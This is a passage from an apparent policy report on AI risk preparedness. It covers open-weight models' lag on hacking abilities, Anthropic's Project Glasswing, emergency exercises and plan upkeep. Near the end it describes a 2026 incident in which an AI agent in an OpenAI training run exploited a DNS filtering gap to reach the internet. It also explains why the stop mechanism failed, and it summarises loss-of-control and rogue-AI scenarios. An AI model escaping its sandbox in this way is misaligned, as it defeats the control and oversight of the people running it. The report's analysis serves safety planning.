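Holding the weights leaves both choices open on day 61, which is the source of the option value that economists calculate. This holds only if nobody steals the weights in the meantime and the tests can tell the two cases apart. The argument doesn't justify holding the weights indefinitely, because a hold that is renewed several times with no new evidence amounts to a ban.

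The developer could also offer the model through its own servers during the hold. Most users would get most of the benefit, and the developer could still withdraw the model. But a hospital that must keep patient records on its own computers would have to wait. Offering the model this way is also not fully reversible, because competitors could train their own models on its answers.

### What a delay can lose for good

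Delay also does irreversible harm. If a model would have helped doctors save lives, releasing it two months later does not bring back the patients who died in between. Winter and Bullock attribute early deaths from air pollution partly to the overregulation of nuclear power, and those deaths are as permanent as deaths in an accident.

A company may not recover its position either. Winter and Bullock cite Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness, which urges the EU to focus on closing its innovation gap with the United States and China. Speed matters greatly in AI because models go out of date quickly. If competitors will overtake a model in eight months, a 60-day hold takes away about a quarter of its time in the lead. Customers who build their software around a rival's model in those two months may never switch back.

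This is a good objection to long holds and to holds that apply to only one of several similar companies. It is weaker if every domestic developer faces the same hold at the same level of capability, since none gains on the others. Developers abroad might still gain, and a government can't do much about that without an international agreement.

Lost market share matters less to the public than to the company, because customers who switch to a rival still get a useful product. Lost medical benefits matter to everyone, but officials can reduce this loss by giving hospitals and researchers supervised access during the hold. Both losses are far smaller than the harm from a catastrophe, so a short hold is usually worth it when there is a serious chance that a model would give the public a new and dangerous ability. If people can already download an equally capable model, the hold causes the same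 losses but protects almost nobody.

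## Measures that lose their value once a capability spreads

Like holds, some other safeguards stop working once a capability spreads, and a government that prepares such measures needs to know how long they will work.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments should make the most of the adaptation buffer, the period before a capability becomes widely available. During this period, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and have a chance to prepare.

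The buffer ends because matching a given level of performance quickly gets cheaper once some model has reached it, even though the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising. Toner writes that an ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can therefore follow progress towards AGI by watching the few companies at the frontier, but if it fears that a novice will make smallpox in a garage, its concern is a fixed level of AI ability that more people can reach each year.

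Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb keeps shrinking. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which delays its end. Testers can make it start earlier, because Toner counts the buffer as starting once there is a clear forecast of a capability, even if no model has it yet. Trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a weapon can therefore add months of preparation without restricting anybody. Under that definition, Toner thought the buffer for help with known pathogens had already started, because OpenAI had reported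 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

### Which safeguards depend on scarcity

| Safeguard | While few developers have the capability | Once anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Keeps the capability from most attackers | Attackers use a different model |
| Account monitoring | Developers can spot misuse and ban the user | Nobody sees what people do on their own computers |
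| Protection of model weights | Stops thieves from ending the buffer early | Attackers have no need to steal |
| Shutdown orders | Officials know which companies to order | Copies run on machines nobody has listed |
| Patched software | Closes flaws before attackers find them | Still closes them |
| Screened DNA orders | Makes it harder to obtain a pathogen's genes | Still makes it harder |
| Trained responders | Limit the damage from the few attacks that occur | Still limit it, but have more work |

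Restricted access, monitoring, security and shutdown orders apply only to a particular model, so they fail when attackers can get an equivalent one elsewhere. Patches, DNA screening and trained responders still work then because they defend against the attack itself, whichever model the attacker uses.

The model-based safeguards lose their value one capability at a time. When open-weight models can hack as well as last spring's best model, the weights of this winter's best model are still worth protecting. A government that sets up a licensing office too late for one capability may therefore have it ready for the next. But Toner warns that a new technique could make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. No licence or shutdown order would help with those models.

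### How long the buffer lasts

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed measurement of the buffer for hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute gave two open-weight models the same tests as earlier closed models and looked for the closed model that each one matched. The lag is the time between the release dates of the open-weight model and the closed model it matched.

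One test set had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A technically minded non-expert could do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight normally need ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had been the best models at hacking four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

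The institute also ran long simulated attacks, mainly on the cyber range The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even at release. The headline lag of four to seven months therefore applies to the better of the two open models.

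AISI found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, so the buffer seems to have shrunk. The figure for long attacks is less certain because it rests on fewer tests. A model that gets stuck halfway through an attack may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan, and these abilities could spread at different speeds. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

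Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and they asked again. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

AISI warned that its result did not predict whether later open models would reproduce the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that by July the best closed models completed nearly all 32 steps of the attack on average. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps.

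In July, the British and American testing centres jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of writing attack code, it never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about 20. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, little more than three months after any model had first done so. Its average was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. A criminal who can try repeatedly may care more about the first success than about the average.

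| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, long attack | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

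The third row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mantell and Stewart (2026), describing the result in *The Epoch Brief*, add that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. They measure the lag back from October, when they were writing, although GLM-5.3 had been available since about early September. Counting from its release, as AISI does, would give a lag of five or six months.

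In the newest paper, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July, while downloadable models have become much more capable. Neither Kimi nor Mythos completed AISI's hardest range.

Other abilities may spread at different speeds. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the frontier in general ability on 3 December. This report has no comparable measurement for biology, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests.

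### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use one of these buffers. On 7 April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, and Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to the model so they could repair their software first. In AISI's tests that month, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

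Axios reports in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* that about 40 organisations got access, including the project's 12 members. Anthropic says there were about 50 initial partners. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that Anthropic offered $100 million of free use, mostly to large technology companies, and donated $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software. Volunteers often maintain this software, and almost every company uses it.

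Restricted access most helped the companies that already had the most security engineers. The makers of equipment for power grids, water works and factories, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, do not appear to have been among the partners. Their customers are slow to apply patches. In a survey IAPS cites, only 15% of organisations that run such equipment patched it at least once a month, mainly because they lacked staff or could not readily stop the machines.

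The partners soon found more flaws than anyone could repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, gives a total of more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It adds that progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and patch flaws, when it had previously depended on how fast they could find them. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, sets out the figures for a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

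- The model reported 23,019 possible flaws.
- People had confirmed 1,587 of them as real and serious.
- Anthropic had told the maintainers about an estimated 530 of these.
- The maintainers had fixed 75.

Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Each report needs someone who knows the code well enough to judge whether the flaw is real, write a fix, and make sure it breaks nothing else. Anthropic could speed up the search for flaws by renting more computers, but nobody could add maintainers that way.

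On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it merged Glasswing with another scheme for security professionals and created three tiers of access, according to the journalist Drew Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. By then the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026).

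It is much harder to establish how many of them have been fixed. On 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 97 repairs for the 1,596 flaws, of all severities, that the company had reported to 281 open-source projects (Openwall, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed repairs for 5,087 flaws in 680 projects by 30 November. The proportion repaired had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the remaining flaws were either still open or had been fixed without confirmation.

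*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives an even lower count. Of the 37,966 findings Anthropic had listed by 9 November, it had published details of 7,349 and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, it had added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 repairs. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it is partly judging a competitor, but anyone can check the listed numbers.

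The difference between 217 and 629 probably comes from record-keeping, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. None of these counts includes repairs that large companies made to their own private software. Glasswing may have achieved most there, but outsiders can't tell. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that there was "something fishy" about the data and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details.

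### How soon rivals caught up

When it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than a month later. AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview, and did better on some shorter tasks.

The two models were less equal than this suggested. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in six of ten attempts and also beat a second range that no model had completed before. GPT-5.5 was also a closed model. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and gave a less restricted one only to vetted defenders, so criminals did not gain the full ability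 in April.

Even so, a single company's restraint protected the public for only a few weeks. After that, protection depended on two companies keeping their safeguards in place, and then on more companies doing the same.

IAPS's forecast for Chinese developers was more accurate than Anthropic's for its rivals. IAPS added the usual seven-month lag to April and expected Chinese developers to match Mythos by November 2026 or sooner. GLM-5.3 came close by early autumn, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the slightly stronger Mythos 5 in November. A rough rule based on past lags would have given a government a useful estimate in this case, despite AISI's sensible warning about extrapolation.

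### Whether Mythos was overstated

Some security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos' cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence and separates two skills that the argument often mixes up: finding a flaw in the code, and exploiting it by working out the exact input that lets an attacker take control.

Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting flaws. On an index of about 15 tests, it was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Some people had thought GPT-5.5 was equally good because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or from tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

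The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given companies free use of its model, so they were also looking much harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Other AI tools had already searched curl, a widely used program for transferring data, before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier tools.

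If older models could already find most of these flaws, the buffer for that skill had begun well before April, and attackers with open models may have been looking for the flaws too. Anthropic's restrictions would then have protected the public mainly from fast, reliable exploits. That protection is still valuable, because a criminal who knows about a flaw but cannot exploit it does little harm. Epoch AI concluded that if everyone had these abilities, companies would have to patch much faster.

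*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) revisits a claim that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, made in early October. He had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 was about as capable and had been available for over a month, with little visible harm. By the end of October he was less sure.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

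In late October, a rush of critical flaws emerged in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code-hosting system GitLab, and the month became known as "Black October". Reports of successful attacks also rose. Lambert still held most of his earlier view but admitted he was "nervous" about it, and conceded that "fine" understated the turbulence for anyone who had not expected any.

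Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks with AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or buying access to closed models from people who resold it illicitly. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), though not all of the break-ins involved AI.

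The timing of the rise fits a buffer of about five months that began in April. But open models may not have caused the rise, because some attackers used illicitly resold access to closed models, and others may have exploited newly published flaws without much help from AI. The resale also shows that account controls can fail while a capability is still scarce.

The British agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. An organisation that had installed its updates was mostly safe from these attackers, whichever model they used. This is good evidence for using the buffer to strengthen defences that will still work after it ends.

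Installing updates promptly has become much more important, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox patches that had not yet reached users. For about $1,000 per version, it built web pages that could steal files from visitors using any of six recent versions. The same method failed against Chrome. IAPS reports that the average time between a flaw's announcement and its first use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. Aspen Digital reports that organisations now take a median of 43 days, up from 32, to fully resolve flaws that attackers are known to be using.

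### What a late start costs

Two invented examples show why some measures still work if they are started late and others don't. Both use a five-month buffer, which is within the range AISI measured.

Suppose a model finds 10,000 flaws in important software five months before the capability spreads, and engineers can fix 1,000 a month. If they start at once, they can fix half of them before it spreads. Each month of delay leaves another 1,000 flaws, or 10% of the total, unfixed when it does.

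Now suppose a government wants to license access, so that only vetted organisations can use models with the dangerous ability. It takes three months to write the rules and vet the first applicants. If officials start at once, the scheme protects the public for the remaining two months, until anyone can download an equivalent model. In general,

months of protection = length of buffer − delay in starting − time to set up

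and the answer is zero if the right-hand side is negative.

| Delay in starting | Flaws fixed before the capability spreads | Protection from licensing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 months |
| 1 month | 40% | 1 month |
| 2 months | 30% | None |
| 3 months | 20% | None |
| 4 months | 10% | None |

A government that hesitates for two months loses the whole benefit of licensing but only two-fifths of the early repairs. It should then drop the licensing scheme for this capability and reassign its staff. The engineers should keep making repairs, even after the buffer ends, because each one still closes a flaw that attackers could use.

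But the percentages understate the harm of starting repairs late. With no delay, 5,000 flaws remain when the capability spreads, and engineers need another five months to fix them. Attackers therefore have an average of 2,500 open flaws over five months, or 12,500 "flaw-months". After a two-month delay, 7,000 flaws remain and take seven months to fix. That is an average of 3,500 open flaws, or 24,500 flaw-months, almost double the exposure. Engineers can reduce the harm by repairing the most dangerous flaws first.

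Licensing benefits far more than repairs do from advance work. A scheme that is ready before the capability appears protects the public for the full five-month buffer. A scheme that officials began on the first day would provide one month of protection if the buffer were four months, and four months if it were seven. Licensing is therefore a fairly good measure if it is prepared in advance and officials decide quickly, as the timing rule for triggers requires, but it is poorly suited to improvisation.

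The repair rate in the example is optimistic for open-source software. Between 22 May and 30 November, confirmed repairs of flaws that Anthropic had reported rose by 532, or about 84 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need more than four years to deal with the rest of the 5,087 flaws.

### Whether to lengthen the buffer

Toner wrote her essay in reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to indefinitely keep malicious actors from getting AI that could cause a catastrophe. In her account, they would do this by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building in safeguards against misuse. She accepts most of their reasoning. She agrees that enough people would attempt a massive attack, that society cannot reliably stop them at present, and that one success could kill thousands or millions.

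She disagrees about the remedy. A given capability gets cheaper every year, so a lasting ban would have to reach further and further into people's private computing, and it would still fail. She suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation want something more modest, such as a delay of a year or two before anyone releases an open version, and she doesn't object to that.

Her argument is convincing against a permanent ban but weaker against trying to gain extra months, and much of the current debate is about how to gain them.

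IAPS wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips. Computing power helps a rival state train better models and improves the attacks an existing model can carry out. In AISI's tests, letting a model do ten times as much work improved its results by up to 59%. Export controls may therefore delay the next capable Chinese model and limit how many attacks a state can run at once. As Toner points out, they do very little to stop a small group from using a model it has already downloaded.

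Limits on open weights act more directly, and developers can impose them. Moonshot removed material about hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The model was still better than its predecessor and matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The measure probably delayed the spread of the strongest abilities a little, at the developer's expense.

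China's government went further in October with draft export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding flaws. Applying these rules to open weights could lengthen the buffer for everyone, because Chinese companies make most of the best open models. In July, the American government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. A ban would probably do more harm than good, since American defenders would give up the models while criminals kept their copies.

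Aspen Digital belongs to a third camp, which expects wider access to help defenders because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can examine their own systems from the inside. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff had to run GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Moonshot makes a similar argument about old software that nobody else bothers to inspect, and Lambert thinks open models help keep attack and defence in balance.

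Those advantages do not lead to repairs by themselves. Aspen Digital warns that giving models to people who cannot judge the results "delivers noise without signal", and it wants the US cybersecurity agency to provide training and worked examples along with the tools. Glasswing supports this, since open-source maintainers still fell behind even though its members had free access to the best model in the world.

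For hacking, money is best spent on the people who check and repair software. In the invented example, an extra month of buffer allows 1,000 more repairs, but doubling the number of engineers allows 5,000 more. At the pace of Glasswing's open-source repairs, an extra month would have allowed only about 84 more. Export controls and limits on open weights give defenders extra time that they cannot yet use well.

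Defenders against biological attacks have no equivalent of a software patch that they can send to everyone within days. A five-month buffer could pass before the first dose of a new vaccine was ready, even if scientists knew which pathogen to prepare for. Toner, writing as a non-expert in biology, mostly suggests preparing long before an attack, with stocks of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and treatments that work against many viruses. Most of these measures take years, and a few extra months before a model with dangerous biological knowledge becomes downloadable could matter much more than they do for hacking.

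## Rehearsing and maintaining the plans

Stockpiled protective equipment, draft bills, contracts and lists of telephone numbers may sit unused for years before an attack. All of them get worse with age unless somebody maintains them.

### How a finished plan decays

Officials who rehearse a plan may leave before it is needed. On 13 January 2017, a week before Donald Trump took office, outgoing American officials took the incoming team through a pandemic exercise. Politico reported that about two-thirds of Trump's representatives at the exercise had left the administration by March 2020.

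Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning about a dangerous model has to pass through five people, each with a 20% chance of changing jobs in any year. After two years, each person has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of still being in the job, and the chance that all five are is about 11%. If somebody checks the list every three months and replaces anyone who has left, the chance that everyone on it is still in the job never falls below about 76%.

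Organisations also change. An American plan from early 2025 would list the US AI Safety Institute as the body to call, but the institute has since changed its name twice and lost two directors in 2026.

Legal references go out of date in the same way. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency published a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. It pointed companies to the protections in a 2015 information-sharing law, but that law lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. During those weeks, a company that relied on the playbook could have taken a legal risk without knowing it.

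Contracts lapse too, and often nobody notices until the equipment is needed. The New York Times reported in April 2020 that more than 2,000 ventilators in the American emergency stockpile did not work. The government's maintenance contract had run out the previous summer, and because of a dispute the new contractor did not start until late January, after the coronavirus had reached the country.

AI plans also become outdated as the technology changes. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

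### An upkeep routine

A plan needs an owner, a review date, a test and a budget. The owner should be a post rather than a named person, so that responsibility passes to whoever holds the job next. A committee is a poor owner because each member can assume that another is checking the plan.

The intervals below are a matter of judgement, but they give an idea of the work involved.

| Part of the plan | What the owner does | How often |
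|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Rings every number, sometimes at night | Every three months |
| Legal powers | Has a lawyer confirm that each law is in force and names the right bodies | Every six months, and when a relevant law changes |
| Contracts | Starts renewal well before the expiry date | Monthly check of the dates |
| Triggers | Compares each threshold with what the newest models can do | After every major release |
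| The whole plan | Runs an unannounced drill with the people who would decide | At least once a year |

Some companies already have part of such a routine. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI formally reviews its framework at least every 12 months, that named executives can propose changes, and that a material change in a model's abilities also requires an update. The last provision is the most useful because an annual review could have missed what happened at OpenAI in late 2026. In August, the company announced new rules for stopping a training run. The rules failed in September, and in November OpenAI described a different system.

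Routine upkeep is cheap. Two officials and one exercise might cost £500,000 a year (an invented figure), which is less than 1% of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. But upkeep is also easy to cut, because nothing visibly goes wrong when it stops. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* warns that without steady funding, live indicators turn into periodic check-ins that give no early warning. The plans' owner could help protect upkeep by reporting every missed test to a parliamentary committee.

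### What Exercise Cygnus found

Britain rehearsed for a pandemic less than four years before Covid-19. In October 2016, more than 950 people from ministries, the health service, prisons and local emergency planning took part in a three-day exercise called Exercise Cygnus. The scenario was set in the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. Ministers and officials held mock meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee.

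The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. It listed 22 detailed lessons, on subjects such as social care capacity and how local plans fitted together. The government did not release the report until October 2020, after a newspaper had published a leaked copy.

By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the 22 actions. A board set up to carry them out had stopped meeting for about a year while officials prepared for leaving the European Union without a deal. The work did produce the draft pandemic bill, among other things.

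The other 14 actions would probably have helped care homes and hospitals, but the exercise began in week seven, with the virus everywhere, so nobody had to ask whether the country could have tested, traced and isolated the first cases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, criticised this assumption that the virus would already be widespread. Britain had prepared for influenza, had concentrated on coping with deaths instead of preventing them, and had relied on a 2011 strategy that ministers abandoned almost as soon as they needed it.

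A smaller exercise in February 2016, called Alice, had come closer. Its scenario was an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, and the participants asked for work on quarantine and contact tracing. Britain was still trying to answer questions about both four years later, in March 2020.

South Korea did better with a much smaller exercise. In December 2019, about two dozen of its disease specialists worked through a scenario in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. They developed a method of testing for a new coronavirus and used it when the first real case arrived the following month. The timing was lucky, and the country had learned from its MERS outbreak in 2015. But it also helped that the specialists who found the gap could fill it themselves, without first sending a report through other departments.

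The inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. The government would have to publish the findings within three months and a plan of action within six. Britain held a large new exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. The publication deadlines would suit AI exercises well, but three years is far too long an interval, given that the AI Security Institute was only a few weeks old three years ago.

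### The playbook that nobody used

In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, staff at the White House's National Security Council wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks of dangerous diseases. It listed the questions officials should ask at each stage, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment, and the decisions that followed, such as when to release the national stockpile.

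Politico reported in March 2020 that the Trump administration had not followed the National Security Council's pandemic playbook. Former officials said that the playbook had never become official policy. The administration replied that the playbook was out of date and that newer biodefence plans had replaced it.

That may be partly true, since the government had published a new national strategy in 2018. But it is a weak defence, because in an emergency somebody has to know which document applies. That job would naturally have belonged to the council's office for global health security, which the White House had disbanded as a separate unit that same year.

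The health department had also run its own exercise, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. Federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals responded to an imaginary influenza from China that killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report in October found that the agencies did not agree on who was in charge. The first American case of Covid-19 came about three months later, too soon for even a willing government to fix much.

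Britain had documented its failings but left most of the work undone. The United States had a decent plan, but the new administration did not regard it as its own. Running an exercise with the real plan in the first months of every new administration would address this second problem better than a longer handover document.

### AI exercises so far

Published AI exercises differ in how closely they resemble the work of an actual crisis.

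| Exercise | Participants | Scenario | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cybersecurity agency, June 2024 | More than 50 experts from government and industry | A security incident in a system that uses AI | Fed into the January 2025 playbook, along with a second exercise that September |
| *Intelligence Rising*, 43 games over four years | Players acting as states and companies | A race to build advanced AI | Races were destabilising, and agreements were hard to keep |
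| RAND's "Robot Insurgency", 2025 | Players acting as the US president's senior security advisers | Deadly cyber attacks by AI agents of unknown origin | The response depended on who or what was to blame |

The first of these is the closest to a drill, because the participants practised telling each other about an incident, as they would have to in reality. *Intelligence Rising* is a strategy game, and its organisers drew their conclusions from watching people play it. What intelligent people do under the game's rules is weak evidence of what governments will do.

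The RAND exercise suggests that officials have responses ready for a hostile state and for criminals, but few for an AI system acting on its own. In the first hours of an attack, they may not know which of the three they face. The detection delay in the timing rule therefore includes both the time to notice the attack and the time to work out its source. A plan that starts only once officials know the source could start very late.

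RAND has also studied how to respond if an AI system had already spread around the world. Michael Vermeer (2025) examined three drastic remedies: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI that would hunt the rogue system. None looked both effective and safe, which is a strong reason to focus on the early hours, when the system is still on machines that somebody can identify. Another 2025 RAND report, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, covers emergency preparedness for loss of control. *The coordination gap* counts such work as progress on planning a response, but notes that it leaves open how each party would know what the others intended to do.

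In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, the broadest early review of American readiness, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote three scenarios and asked how the federal government would detect and respond to each. No players acted out the scenarios. In the first, an AI system that does AI research escapes its developer's control. In the second, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights. In the third, users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

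They made ten recommendations, including a hotline staffed by people who could recognise an AI emergency, inspectors inside the companies, formal plans with triggers, and regular drills. They pointed out that AI risk did not appear in the National Preparedness Report. Companies have since let in outside evaluators on their own terms, but those evaluators lack an inspector's authority.

In the study's loss-of-control scenario, an existing model has already made its developer's research two to three times faster, and its successor is expected to bring a tenfold gain. A few employees are alarmed but do not know whom to call. In 2024 this situation was still hypothetical, but METR recently estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice the historical rate, which is close to the scenario's starting point. Officials who reuse the scenario should start it from a more advanced point so that they don't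 rehearse for something that has already happened.

An inventory such as Britain's National Capabilities Assessment of 2026 can help to show which powers and teams exist on paper, but only a drill shows how long it takes to reach the right engineer in the middle of the night.

### OpenAI's halt in September 2026

OpenAI has provided the best test so far of whether a developer can stop its own work. Under a rule it introduced after the Hugging Face breach, monitoring tools were meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and staff had to pause the run at once if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

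The real test came about a month later, on 20 September, when an agent was answering research questions in a training run that gave it access only to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later.

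The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Detection was faster than the August rule required, but the halt took five times as long as the rule allowed. If OpenAI had raised a false alarm on a harmless run and timed the stop, it would very likely have found the fault earlier.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did gain access, and monitoring caught it. The safety case also needed a third assumption, that staff or software would promptly stop a run after an alert, and safety depended on that assumption for two and a half hours.

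OpenAI then went beyond halting the failed run and paused training, evaluation and any tool use by its most capable models. It said work would resume once it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for other gaps. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the model involved would not return to training and that OpenAI planned a new run with better alignment.

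The halt ended on 1 October, after 11 days, during which OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company had also paused some training for two weeks in August. A leading developer can evidently interrupt its most valuable work for a week or two and then resume it, which weakens the claim that any pause would be ruinous. But OpenAI chose to stop, set the conditions for restarting, and decided when it had met them, so the episode is little evidence of how a company would respond to an official's order that it opposed.

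In November OpenAI described the replacement for the stopping mechanism that had failed. *Managing frontier AI risk* gives an overview of the path from training to public release, and a companion page, *Control Room*, explains the new system. Control Room tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure. It can halt that output within 35 seconds, and the output also stops if Control Room itself fails. The stop is built into the systems that run the models, so it does not depend on researchers remembering to build an off switch into each program. The 35-second delay comes from stored permissions that take time to expire, and 日本時事新聞 reports that engineers are trying to eliminate it.

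The 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic rule decides to intervene, so they exclude the time it takes to notice trouble and decide what to do. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, so nobody has to make the decision in that case. In less clear-cut cases, a hesitant manager could still delay the response by hours.

At the scale of current research, AI agents can do a lot of work in even 35 seconds. OpenAI mentions a project in which 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. In 35 seconds, that many agents do about 97 hours of work between them. In the 12 minutes that detection took in September, they would do 2,000 hours, so faster detection would now help far more than a faster switch.

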